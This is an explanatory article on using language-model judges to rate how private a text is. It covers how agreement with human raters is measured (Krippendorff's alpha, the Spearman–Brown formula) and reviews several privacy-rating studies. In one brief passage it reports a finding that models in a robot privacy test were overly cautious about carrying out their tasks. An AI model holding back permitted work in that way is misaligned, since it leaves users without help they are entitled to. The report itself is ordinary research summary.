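# Whose view of privacy a language-model judge represents: the average rating, demographic groups and individual people

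## What a privacy judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers use in place of a human to rate or compare texts. A privacy judge is an LLM judge used for privacy questions, such as how sensitive a message is or whether an AI assistant revealed something it should have left out. Researchers check a privacy judge by comparing its ratings with people's ratings. Because people disagree about privacy, the result depends on whose ratings the researchers use and how they combine them.

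The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which proposed the method for evaluating chatbots. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge usually either scores one text at a time or picks the better of two. In both cases, the researcher writes a prompt with the instructions that a human rater would get, adds the text, and reads the score or choice from the model's reply. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues did this for 20 existing collections of human ratings, mostly with the original instructions as the prompt. In one collection, the task is to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that a given line belongs to a particular telephone conversation.

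They also explain why nobody should trust the scores without checking them. A model may make errors or show biases that people do not. The company behind a closed model can also retrain or withdraw it, and then no one can repeat the measurement.

### Why privacy research wants a judge, and what the judge rates

Software that removes names from court records, or rewrites a post to disguise its author, needs a test of whether it worked, but there is no agreed measure of privacy in text. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) describes the usual substitutes, including the success rate of a simulated attacker and the distance in meaning between two versions of a text. These measures are useful, but *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) points out that each covers a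 specific, well-defined threat, not the broader human sense of what is sensitive. For example, a post about a miscarriage may seem private to most readers even if it can't be traced to its writer.

The direct alternative is to ask people, which takes time and money. Having fifty people rate each of a thousand texts means collecting 50,000 ratings, with a new round whenever the software changes. Raters also get tired, misread instructions and contradict themselves. The main appeal of a model is that it can produce the same number of scores quickly and cheaply.

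Meisenbacher and colleagues wrote a five-point scale for their study with 677 human raters, and Loiseau and colleagues later reused it. In this scale, a direct identifier is something like a name or telephone number. An indirect identifier is a detail, such as a job or home town, that helps narrow down who the person is.

| Privacy rating | Label | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Nothing private or sensitive, and no identifiers of either kind |
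| 2 | Mostly not private | Perhaps some indirect identifiers, but little that is sensitive |
| 3 | Somewhat private | Some identifiers, direct or indirect; somewhat personal |
| 4 | Very private | Several identifiers and clearly personal information |
| 5 | Extremely private | Highly sensitive information; clearly not something to make public |

Meisenbacher and colleagues tried two prompts. The short one describes only the two ends of the scale and allows any number between them. The longer one defines all five levels and requires the judge to write a reason before giving a number. The human raters read the same five definitions, so if a person and a judge with the longer prompt disagree, the difference is hard to attribute to their instructions.

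Here is an invented text to rate:

> My sister starts chemotherapy at the county hospital on Monday, and I still haven't told my manager why I need the week off.

The message contains no name, but it mentions a serious illness, a family tie, a place and a date. A rater who looks for identifiers might give it a 1 or 2, while a rater who goes by the subject might give it a 4 or 5. Either rating fits the definitions, because the scale combines how easily a reader could identify someone with how intimate the content is. Among the sample texts that Loiseau and colleagues print, a tweet about the first day of spring is rated 1, and a post about years of anxiety and depression is rated 5, although the printed passage names nobody.

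The scale also leaves out the circumstances in which a text is shared. Neither the rater nor the judge is given information on whether the message about the sister went to a close friend or onto an office noticeboard. Loiseau and colleagues list audience, purpose and setting among the factors future judges should consider.

A second kind of privacy judge does get some of those circumstances. It evaluates AI agents, which are assistants that can read a user's email, calendar and files and act for them, for instance by sending a message. The judge gets the user's request and the agent's message, and decides whether the message leaks private details. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), human raters made the same judgment. They read a short story about the situation and two candidate messages, marked each message for leaks and for missing information, chose the better one and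 explained their choice in writing. The mark for missing information matters because a blank message would leak nothing.

Tamber and colleagues object to earlier tests of agents in which an LLM judged privacy without any human ratings behind it. They write that the judge's "own hidden biases and limited understanding" then replace human input. They also hold that human judgment is part of what makes a disclosure a violation. If they are right, people's ratings are the standard for a privacy judge, whereas a problem in arithmetic has a correct answer whatever raters think. It then matters a good deal which people give the ratings and how those ratings are combined.

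### Four things a judge could match

*Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters by Xu and Jurgens (2026), sorts prediction methods by what they predict: a single consensus label, each rater's own answer, one answer per group of raters, or the full spread of answers. A privacy judge can predict any of these four. The consensus is usually the average rating, which is the mean of all human ratings of one text. The spread is the rating distribution, which is the share of people who chose each point on the scale.

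Suppose five people rate the chemotherapy message 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, for an average of 3. A judge that gives the message a 3 matches the average and one person, but misses the other four people by two points each, half the length of the scale. A judge that gives it a 1 matches two people but misses the average by two points. Which judge is better depends on whether the goal is to match the average or to match as many people as possible.

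The average also hides the split between these five people, two of whom see nothing private in the message while two others see something that nobody should publish. Five people who all chose 3 would produce the same average. The rating distribution keeps the difference, with 40% at 1, 20% at 3 and 40% at 5. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) scores predicted distributions on this kind of scale with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. If we read the judge's 3 as a prediction that everybody chooses 3, then 40% has to move down two points and 40% up two points. The distance is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, compared with zero for the unanimous text.

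Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition on predicting human disagreement about matters such as irony and sarcasm, with one task for predicting the distribution of answers and another for predicting each rater's answer. A system can get the distribution right and still be wrong about individuals. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and a system predicts 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 for them in that order, its distribution is exactly right, but its individual predictions are off by 3.2 points on average and only the third is correct. A system that predicts every person's rating correctly also gets the distribution and the average right.

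Privacy researchers similarly distinguish general norms from a user's own preferences. Data sets of general norms come from laws or pooled survey answers. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that these data sets are not enough for an assistant that has to decide for one particular user.

The five ratings don't show whether the judge matches each group's average unless we also know who gave which rating. If the three people who gave 1, 1 and 3 are under forty and the two who gave 5 are older, the group averages are about 1.7 and 5, and the judge's 3 fits neither group. But if the younger raters gave 1, 3 and 5 and the older ones gave 1 and 5, both groups average 3, and all of the disagreement is within the groups.

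### Krippendorff's alpha

The percentage of texts on which two raters give the same answer summarizes their agreement across a study's hundreds of texts in one number, but *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) finds this measure flawed in nearly every respect. Exact matches become rarer as a scale gets more points, so percentages from different scales are not comparable, and 0% does not correspond to what guessing would produce. On a rating scale, the percentage also counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5.

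Meisenbacher and colleagues and Loiseau and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspaper articles and similar material. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

With squared distances, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the pool, whichever texts they belong to. If raters always agree, observed disagreement is 0 and alpha is 1. If two ratings of the same text differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random, alpha is 0. A negative alpha means raters disagree more than they would by chance.

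Suppose two raters give three texts the ratings (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 3). The squared differences are 0, 0 and 4, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. The expected disagreement is calculated from all six ratings together (1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5), which form 15 pairs.

- Six pairs join a 1 and a 3, with a squared difference of 4 each: 24 in all.
- Two pairs join a 1 and the 5, with 16 each: 32.
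- Three pairs join a 3 and the 5, with 4 each: 12.
- The other four pairs join equal ratings and add nothing.

The total is 68, and 68 ÷ 15 is 4.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.33 ÷ 4.53, or about 0.71.

If the second rater's last rating changes from 3 to 1, the two raters still agree exactly on two texts out of three, so the percentage stays at 67%. The observed disagreement rises to 5.33 and the expected disagreement is also 5.33, so alpha drops to 0. One large disagreement can have this effect because there are only three texts.

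The choice of squared distance affects alpha. Krippendorff calculates alpha with several distances for one set of ratings, in which four observers rated twelve items. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the distance depends on rank order, and 0.849 with squared differences, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. Two alphas are comparable only if they use the same kind of distance. The customary minimum is 0.667, and many social scientists want at least 0.8 before they draw more than tentative conclusions from the data.

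Alpha is practical for surveys because it can be calculated even when ratings are missing. No volunteer will rate hundreds of texts, so each person rates a few, and the calculation uses only the texts that two raters have in common. Meisenbacher and colleagues chose it mainly for this reason.

A researcher can calculate alpha for a judge in two ways, and a reported alpha means little unless the reader knows which was used. One way is to treat the average ratings as a single rater's and compare the judge with that rater. The other, pairwise agreement, is to calculate alpha between the judge and each person separately, on the texts that person rated, and then take the mean over all the people. The chemotherapy message shows how much the two can differ. If the judge gives it a 3, the squared difference from the average rating is 0, but the squared differences from the five people's ratings are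 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.2.

Neither version shows who disagrees, and this is by design. Hayes and Krippendorff require a good measure to treat raters as interchangeable, so that the result does not depend on who did the rating. That makes sense for coders who sort newspaper articles under common instructions, because their individual quirks are errors. In a privacy survey, a rater's quirks may be the opinions the researcher wants to collect. Suppose two raters score three texts (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), and two others score them (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 3). One rater in the first pair is always a point more cautious than the other, while neither rater in the second pair is. Alpha is 0.55 for both pairs. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that most of the common agreement scores also cannot compare agreement between groups of raters unless they are extended.

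Alpha also doesn't show why people disagree. Xu and Jurgens complain that it mixes up ambiguity with unreliability. A careless click, a sentence with two readings, a vague definition on the scale, and a settled difference of opinion about illness and family all lower it. Alpha can also hide the pattern of disagreement, because it compares one average with another. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) gives an example of two data sets that both have an alpha of 0.33, while a measure that accounts for the pattern gives 0.26 for one and 0.98 for the other.

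## Agreement with the average rating

The main evidence that a judge can match the average privacy rating comes from Meisenbacher and colleagues, who had 677 people and 13 language models score the same 250 texts. The results support the claim for the larger models. The study also suggests that models are more objective than people and tend to overrate privacy, but the evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks.

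### How the study worked

The texts came from ten public collections: blog posts, emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, posts from a mental-health forum, tweets, reviews from Trustpilot and from Yelp, and three sets of posts from the discussion site Reddit (confessions, requests for legal advice, and posts about mental health). The researchers took 25 texts from each. Seven collections record the writer's identity or gender. For these, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess that attribute from the text alone, ranked the texts by the classifier's confidence, and picked texts at even steps along the ranking. They chose texts from the other three collections at random.

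The ranking ensures that the sample varies in how recognisable the authors are, but not necessarily in how private the content is. For example, a classifier might recognise a restaurant reviewer from a favourite phrase even if the review contains nothing private.

Seven of the models were closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the company's service. Three of these came from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Anthropic. The other six, from Meta and Google, were open, meaning that anyone can download them. These ranged in size from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model rated each text five times with each of the two prompts, and the researchers averaged the five scores. They discarded replies without a readable score. One of the smallest models, Gemma 3 1B, never produced a readable score for the medical questions.

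The human raters came from 45 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to be at least 21, fluent in English and have finished high school. Each person rated 20 texts, two from each collection, and each text received about 55 ratings. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the average of 55 ratings typically lies within about 0.2 points of what a far larger group of similar people would give. With only five raters per text, the margin would be about 0.6 points, which would make the average a poor standard for comparison.

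The 13,540 human ratings cost £2,031, or about 15 pence each. Meisenbacher and colleagues estimate that 16,250 model ratings cost less than $20, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. The gap is wider for an average rating, which requires dozens of people per text but only one model. The human ratings for one text cost about £8 in total, while five runs of a model cost less than a cent. The researchers still needed the human ratings to check the models.

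### Agreement among models and among people

Meisenbacher and colleagues first calculated agreement among the models and among the people. The figures for models come from the longer prompt, except in the first row.

| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All 13 models, short prompt | 0.54 |
| All 13 models, longer prompt | 0.58 |
| Seven closed models | 0.84 |
| Six open models | 0.37 |
| Two largest open models (12 and 70 billion parameters) | 0.83 |
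| Two mid-sized open models (3 and 4 billion) | 0.55 |
| Two smallest open models (1 billion each) | 0.13 |
| People, all ratings together | 0.39 |
| People, average over pairs | 0.54 |

Defining all five levels in the longer prompt helped only a little. Model size made a much bigger difference. The two largest open models agree with each other about as well as the closed models do, while the two smallest agree hardly more than they would by chance. The overall figure of 0.58 combines these groups, so it doesn't describe any one of them well.

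High agreement among models shows that they are consistent, but consistent raters can share a bias. The agreement therefore doesn't justify Meisenbacher and colleagues' inference that an LLM may be "a more objective evaluator than humans". OpenAI's three models have an alpha of 0.98 with each other, so they are close to being one rater counted three times. The comparison with humans also favours the models, because each model's score is an average of five runs, while each person answered once, and an average varies less than a single answer.

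The overall alpha among people is 0.39, far below the customary minimum of 0.667. From the pairwise figure of 0.54, Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that any two people agree more, on average, than the whole sample does. This conclusion is hard to accept, because the overall alpha is already based on differences between pairs of ratings of the same text.

The pairwise figure also rests on very little data. Two people who each rate 20 of 250 texts have, on average, 20 × 20 ÷ 250 = 1.6 texts in common. If they share only one text and rate it differently, their two ratings make up the whole pool, so the observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is 0, however far apart the ratings are. If they rate it the same, both kinds of disagreement are 0 and alpha is undefined. Meisenbacher and colleagues don't explain how they handled such pairs. The 0.39 is therefore the safer measure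 of how much people agree, and the 0.54 is an unreliable benchmark for a model.

### Models compared with people

The researchers compared each model's ratings with the average human rating of each text, and then with each person's ratings separately. They report very strong agreement with the average. Agreement with individuals was lower, at about the level they had found between two people, mainly because individual ratings contain differences that averaging cancels out.

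Loiseau and colleagues later ran another model, Mistral Large 3, on the same 250 texts. Its alpha was 0.716 with the average rating and 0.502 pairwise. The 0.716 clears the customary minimum but not the stricter threshold of 0.8. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from the same company, reached only 0.563 with the average and 0.409 pairwise, so it takes a capable model to match the average well.

The pairwise alpha of 0.502 is an average over raters, with a standard deviation of 0.264. Mistral Large 3 agreed with some raters about as well as with the average rating, and with others only slightly. Some of this spread is chance, since each rater's alpha is based on only 20 texts.

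### Whether models overrate privacy

In the pooled ratings collected by Meisenbacher and colleagues, models chose 1 and 2 less often than people did, and 3 and 4 more often. The models' overall mean was 2.6, against 2.4 for people. One sample text was a Reddit post that names nobody, in which the user mourns the dinners they used to share with their father, who now has Parkinson's disease and dementia. Models rated it 3.8 on average, and people rated it 3.0. The researchers cautiously conclude that LLMs may tend to overestimate how private a text is.

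Most of the better models don't fit this description. Six of the 13 have a mean below the human 2.4: all three GPT models (2.2 each), Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.3), Gemma 3 12B (2.2) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.1). The four smallest open models have means between 2.9 and 3.6, with an average of 3.2. The other nine models average 2.3, slightly below the human mean, so the overall excess comes from the four small models.

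The high scores of the smallest models are also hard to interpret as caution about privacy. Llama 3.2 1B mostly failed to tell the Yelp reviews from the mental-health forum posts. It gave them average scores of 3.7 and 3.8, while people gave them 1.7 and 3.2.

The next table shows the comparison by collection. It averages the means that Meisenbacher and colleagues report for each model, with one average for the nine larger models (the seven closed and the two largest open ones) and another for the four small ones.

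| Collection | People | Nine larger models | Four small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Tweets | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Blog posts | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Enron emails | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Medical questions | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Reddit, mental health | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Reddit, legal advice | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Mental-health forum | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
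| Reddit, confessions | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

For tweets, the mean of all 13 models matches the human mean of 1.6, but only because their errors cancel out. The larger models scored tweets half a point too low and the small ones a full point too high. The same thing happens with blog posts, where both means are 2.1.

Larger models do overrate posts on the mental-health forum. None of the nine scored these posts lower than people did. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human mean of 3.2, the GPT models averaged 3.4 or 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 4.3 and 4.5. The topic alone doesn't explain this, because on the Reddit posts about mental health the larger models averaged only 0.1 points higher than people, and the GPT models scored lower than people. Part of the gap probably arose because some raters called any text harmless, however intimate, if they couldn't identify its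 author.

At the other end of the scale, the larger models give lower ratings than people do. The GPT models gave every tweet a 1, while people averaged 1.6. This could happen even if a model always gave the most common human answer. If seven people in ten rate a tweet 1 and the other three rate it 3, the most common answer is 1 but the average is 1.6. The means can't show whether a model misjudged what most people think or matched the most common answer and still missed the average.

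These differences matter when software acts on the score. Suppose a program withholds every text with a rating of 4 or more. It would withhold most of the forum posts if Claude 3.5 Haiku were the judge and far fewer if GPT-4o were, although both models agree reasonably well with people over all the texts.

Meisenbacher and colleagues note that, for every collection, at least one of the 13 models came within 0.1 points of the human mean. This is limited evidence of agreement, because no single model came that close on all ten collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash came that close on seven, the most of any model, but scored tweets half a point too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the human mean exactly on tweets but missed it by 1.3 points on the mental-health forum. Picking the right model for a new kind of text would therefore require human ratings of that text first.

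### From one model's ratings to a test for anonymisation software

Even a good judge is awkward to use on private texts, because sending them to an outside company for rating discloses them. An organisation can avoid this by running a very large model on its own computers, but few have the hardware. Loiseau and colleagues tried to solve both problems with distillation, training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

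The large model, or teacher, was Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. It rated about 200,000 texts from the same ten collections, excluding the 250 that people had rated. Nearly half got a 1 and about 6% got a 5. Loiseau and colleagues then trained several small classifiers to predict these ratings. The best of them, Ettin-150M, has about 150 million parameters. On texts it hadn't seen in training, it gave the same rating as the teacher 75% of the time, while always answering 1 would have matched the teacher 46% of the time. It was most reliable on harmless texts and less reliable in the middle of the scale, where most of its mistakes were off by one point.

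The researchers then tested the classifier on the 250 texts with human ratings. Its alpha was 0.737 with the average rating and 0.514 pairwise, slightly higher than the teacher's 0.716 and 0.502. This is surprising because the classifier was trained on the teacher's ratings and no human ones. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that the teacher's ratings vary somewhat at random and that training on so many of them smooths this out. They haven't tested this explanation, and a difference of 0.021 on 250 texts could also be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the classifier kept nearly all of the teacher's agreement with people. An even smaller version, with 17 million parameters, reached 0.708. These results cover only English texts from the ten collections used to train the classifiers.

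A cheap, local judge makes it possible to test anonymisation software on thousands of documents. The judge scores each document before and after the software removes identifying details, and the average drop in score serves as the measure of success. Loiseau and colleagues tried this on 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which legal experts had already marked the details that could identify someone. They replaced different sets of these details with a redaction mark and compared the scores.

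| What the researchers masked | Mean privacy rating | Share of documents rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 25.2% |
| Direct identifiers, such as names (1,612 items) | 2.91 | 30.5% |
| Indirect identifiers, such as age or profession (19,197 items) | 3.02 | 28.5% |
| Both kinds | 1.39 | 84.1% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 3.56 | 17.3% |

Most of these results make sense. Per item, masking a name lowers the score far more than masking an age or a profession. Masking both kinds of information lowers the score by 1.86 points, more than three times the sum of the separate drops (0.34 + 0.23 = 0.57). A reader can often identify the person from either the name or the other details, so it is reasonable that the score falls sharply only when both are masked.

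The rise in the score under random masking is harder to defend. Loiseau and colleagues regard it as reassuring, because it shows that redaction marks alone don't lower the score. They attribute the rise to random gaps making the text less coherent and leaving identifying content in place. But deleting words can't reveal anything new about the people in a case, so a measure of what a document discloses should stay level or fall. The classifier may have treated the gaps themselves as a sign of secrecy. If so, software that removes too little could score worse than software that does nothing. Human readers might also find a patchily censored judgment more sensitive than the original, but the experiment included no human ratings of the court documents, masked or unmasked. The drop from 3.25 to 1.39 therefore shows that the classifier responds to the experts' choices, not that people would see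 the same improvement.

Loiseau and colleagues describe the score as a measure of perceived sensitivity, not of the risk that someone will identify a person, and they advise against using it to make decisions without human oversight. They also propose using it to train rewriting software, which would search for the smallest changes that lower the score. The classifier's errors would then matter more, because the software would learn to make any change that lowers the score, including changes that make no difference to a human reader. The only human opinion in this process is the average rating of 250 other texts, which the researchers used to check the classifier after training it.

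### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have replaced all 13 models in the original study. The closed models whose names or descriptions include a date are from July 2024 to May 2025, and the companies behind them have released several generations since. The test by Loiseau and colleagues, published in March 2026, appears to be the only later test on the same 250 texts, and no one seems to have repeated the original study with the leading models of late 2026.

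Given how much better the larger models did in 2025, current models probably match the average rating at least as well overall. But a newer model isn't necessarily closer to people on every kind of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human mean on the mental-health forum, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, overshot it by 1.1 points. A team that replaces its judge with a newer version can't assume the old and new scores are comparable.

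Tests of related tasks give some idea of how later models behave. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, on decisions that a household or office robot might face. In one task, the model rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate an action was in the circumstances, such as starting to clean a room during a private meeting. The researchers compared its rating with the average from five people with PhD-level education. In a related task, the model chose the best of three actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in these changing situations, with 59% accuracy.

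Shen and colleagues also found that models were too cautious about carrying out their tasks and not cautious enough about privacy, which is the opposite of overrating privacy. Gemini and GPT-5 models had leaked no secrets in an older text-only test, so good results on written material may not carry over to other settings. Still, an average of five similar people is a much less stable standard than an average of 55 people from 45 countries.

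Tamber and colleagues' 2026 study of messages written by AI agents used an even smaller group for each case, usually two or three people from a pool of 599. Two raters gave the same answer about whether a message leaked private information 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as alpha does, was 0.558. When the researchers gave a judge people's ratings and written explanations of two other messages for the same request, its decisions were more reliable than when it rated unaided. The drawback is that people must rate examples for every new request, and avoiding that work was the main reason for using a judge.

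## Why agreement with individuals is lower

Mistral Large 3 had an alpha of 0.716 with the average privacy rating but only 0.502 with individual people. Even a judge that knew the average rating of every text exactly would agree much less with individuals than with the average, and the gap would be larger than Mistral's. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Mistral fails to understand some of those people.

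### How personal deviations limit agreement

One person's rating of one text has two parts:

rating = the text's mean + the person's deviation

The text's mean is the average rating that a very large group of similar people would give it. The deviation is one person's rating minus that mean. If the message about the sister's chemotherapy has a mean of 3 and someone rates it 5, the deviation is +2.

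Suppose that one person's deviations have nothing to do with anyone else's. The variance of the ratings (the square of their standard deviation) is then the variance of the text means plus the variance of the deviations. Reliability, written r, is the share that comes from the texts:

r = variance of text means ÷ variance of all ratings

This share also determines how strongly ratings correlate. A correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they are unrelated. It equals the variance the two sets share, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Two people's ratings have only the text means in common, so their correlation is r. A judge that always gives the text's mean shares the same amount of variance with each person, but its ratings vary less because they contain no deviations from that mean. Dividing by its smaller standard deviation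 gives a correlation of √r, which is higher than r.

In the study with 677 raters, people's overall alpha of 0.39 is a reasonable estimate of r. Two people's ratings would then correlate at 0.39, and a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with one person's at √0.39, or 0.62. No judge that gives the same rating for everyone can do better on average. The perfect judge's rating would typically differ from a person's by about 1.1 points on the scale, and two people's ratings would differ by about 1.5.

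Averaging removes most of this limit because high and low deviations cancel out. The average of n people's deviations has only 1/n of the variance, so the reliability of an average rating is:

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that the result, the reliability, is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n raters. A perfect judge correlates with such an average at the square root of the reliability. For r = 0.39, the reliability is 0.76 with five raters per text, 0.90 with 14, and 0.97 with 55.

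| Whose ratings are compared | Formula | Correlation if r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | r | 0.39 |
| A perfect judge and one person | √r | 0.62 |
| One person and the average of 55 others | √(r × 0.97) | 0.62 |
| The averages of two separate groups of 55 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| A perfect judge and the average of 55 people | √0.97 | 0.99 |

Real ratings can follow this pattern closely. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyses the scores that 80 trained raters gave to language learners' speech. Two raters' scores correlated at about 0.39 on average, almost the same as the estimate for privacy. A single rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion, and the 80-rater average had a reliability of about 0.98.

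The figures for privacy ratings are approximate because alpha only approximates r. The two are nearly equal if alpha uses squared distances and there are many ratings, but Meisenbacher and colleagues don't state which distance they used. Deviations also vary in size between texts. The standard deviation of ratings was 0.8 for Trustpilot reviews and 1.4 for Reddit confessions. This is partly because a text with a mean near 1 leaves little room for lower ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a limit for a perfect predictor that allows for such unequal disagreement.

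The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that additional raters are interchangeable with the existing ones, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) points out. The 0.97 therefore means that another 55 people recruited in the same way would give nearly the same averages, but people recruited elsewhere might not.

We convert the limit to an alpha to compare it with Mistral's figures. With squared distances, a judge that always gives the text's mean has an alpha of 2r ÷ (1 + r) with one person, which is 0.56 for r = 0.39. Its alpha with the average of 55 people would be 0.99. The gap is 0.43, about twice Mistral's gap of 0.21. The gap can grow as a judge gets better at matching the average.

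Individual people use the ends of the scale more than averages do, so a judge could raise its alpha with them above 0.56, to 0.62 at most, by exaggerating the differences between texts. Mistral's 0.502 is still fairly close to the most that any single set of ratings could achieve.

### What a low pairwise figure can show

Low agreement between a judge and individuals could mean that people disagree a lot or that the judge estimates the average poorly. Comparing the agreement with its highest possible value helps to tell these apart. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model that estimated how safe a street looks in a photograph. The model's estimates correlated at only 0.125 with single human ratings and at 0.262 with each photograph's average rating. People disagreed so much that even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.37 with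 single ratings. The model reached about 34% of that limit and 35% of the limit for averages. It was therefore about equally weak on both measures, and its correlation with single ratings was lower because people disagreed.

A low pairwise correlation also can't show that a judge represents a particular group poorly. Suppose individuals deviate from the average rating completely at random, so that women and men, or younger and older people, have the same average rating for every text. The perfect judge would then represent every group equally well, but its correlation with individuals would still be only 0.62.

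A judge's poor agreement with one group may also barely change its average agreement with individuals. If a judge correlates at 0.62 with 90% of the raters and at 0.40 with the rest, the average is 0.60. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude from the lower pairwise agreement that models "cannot capture the unique perspectives and experiences of all represented demographics". That may be true, but testing it requires comparing the models with each group separately.

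The spread of the individual figures is more informative than their average. With 20 texts per person, chance alone would give the alphas a standard deviation of very roughly 0.15. For Mistral it was 0.264, so some people probably are closer to the average than others. In the speech data, the median rater correlated with the consensus at 0.73, well above the mean of 0.62, because a minority of raters agreed with it much less. A similar minority among the privacy raters could include both careless people and people with a settled but unusual view of privacy, and we can't distinguish them using alpha.

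### Which human figure to compare a judge with

Meisenbacher and colleagues report that the models agree with individuals about as much as two people agree with each other, which they measure as a pairwise alpha of 0.54. Loiseau and colleagues use the same benchmark and conclude the same about their classifier. But the human figure and the model figures were calculated from very different amounts of data.

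Any two participants had only about 1.6 texts in common on average. If the assignment had been purely random, about 18% of pairs would have shared no texts and another 33% only one, too few in either case for a meaningful alpha.

Two shared texts are hardly better. Suppose one person always rates a text one point stricter than another person does. If their ratings are 1 and 2 for the first text and 4 and 5 for the second, alpha is 0.85. If their ratings are 1 and 2 for both texts, alpha is −0.5, although they still differ by one point on each text. A model, by contrast, shares 20 texts with every participant.

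Mistral's agreement with individuals, 0.502, is well above the more reliable overall human alpha of 0.39, so the model agrees with a typical person more than another person would. We should expect this from a judge that follows the average, because its ratings don't add a second set of personal deviations from that average.

Agreement between two people is too low a benchmark for a judge's agreement with the average, because an average contains less noise than a single person's score, as *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows for essay marks. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) instead compares each rater with the average of all the other raters. For the privacy ratings, the arithmetic above puts the alpha for this comparison at about 0.56 for a typical person. Mistral's alpha of 0.716 is clearly higher, but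 well below the 0.99 that a perfect judge could reach.

### Strictness and reactions to particular texts

A personal deviation can itself have two parts:

deviation = the person's general strictness + the person's reaction to this text

A strict person might rate everything a point higher than most people do. A judge could correct for this by adding a point to every rating it predicts for them. People also differ in how they react to particular texts. Someone might rate health matters two points higher than most people and names two points lower. Their average rating could then be ordinary, and adding the same number to every prediction would not improve them.

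This explains how the two pairs of raters differ, though both have an alpha of 0.55. The first pair scored three texts (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), so subtracting a point from the first rater's scores makes them agree perfectly. The second pair scored them (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 3), and a correction of this kind barely helps.

Comments from 479 of the participants suggest that reactions to particular texts matter in privacy ratings. One person wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Another went mostly by topic and considered mental health more private than reviews. These two people could have the same average rating over their 20 texts and still give opposite ratings to an anonymous post about depression and a business email full of names. Others considered how embarrassed the writer would be if people found out who wrote the text.

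Meisenbacher and colleagues don't report how much of the deviation comes from strictness. Correcting for strictness would raise the limit on a judge's correlation with individuals from 0.62 to 0.75 if it accounted for half the deviation, but only to 0.68 if it accounted for a quarter. They have released the ratings, so others could calculate the share. Twenty ratings per person are enough to estimate someone's strictness to within about a quarter of a point.

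*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of how people and language models appraise emotional situations, offers some evidence from outside privacy. People rated scenarios on 17 dimensions, and the researchers calculated how each person's ratings differed from those of others who had read the same scenario. They then split each person's scenarios into two random halves and compared these differences between the halves. The correlation was 0.659, and it fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people. Because the halves contained different scenarios, these differences must be habits that carry over from one text to another. But the habits covered 17 dimensions, so correcting for them might take more than one number per person.

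Some of what looks like a reaction to a text is also noise, since the same person might rate it 3 today and 4 next week. Even a judge with perfect information about a person's opinions couldn't predict this noise. Separating it from lasting opinions would require asking people to rate the same text twice, but in the privacy study nobody rated a text more than once.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

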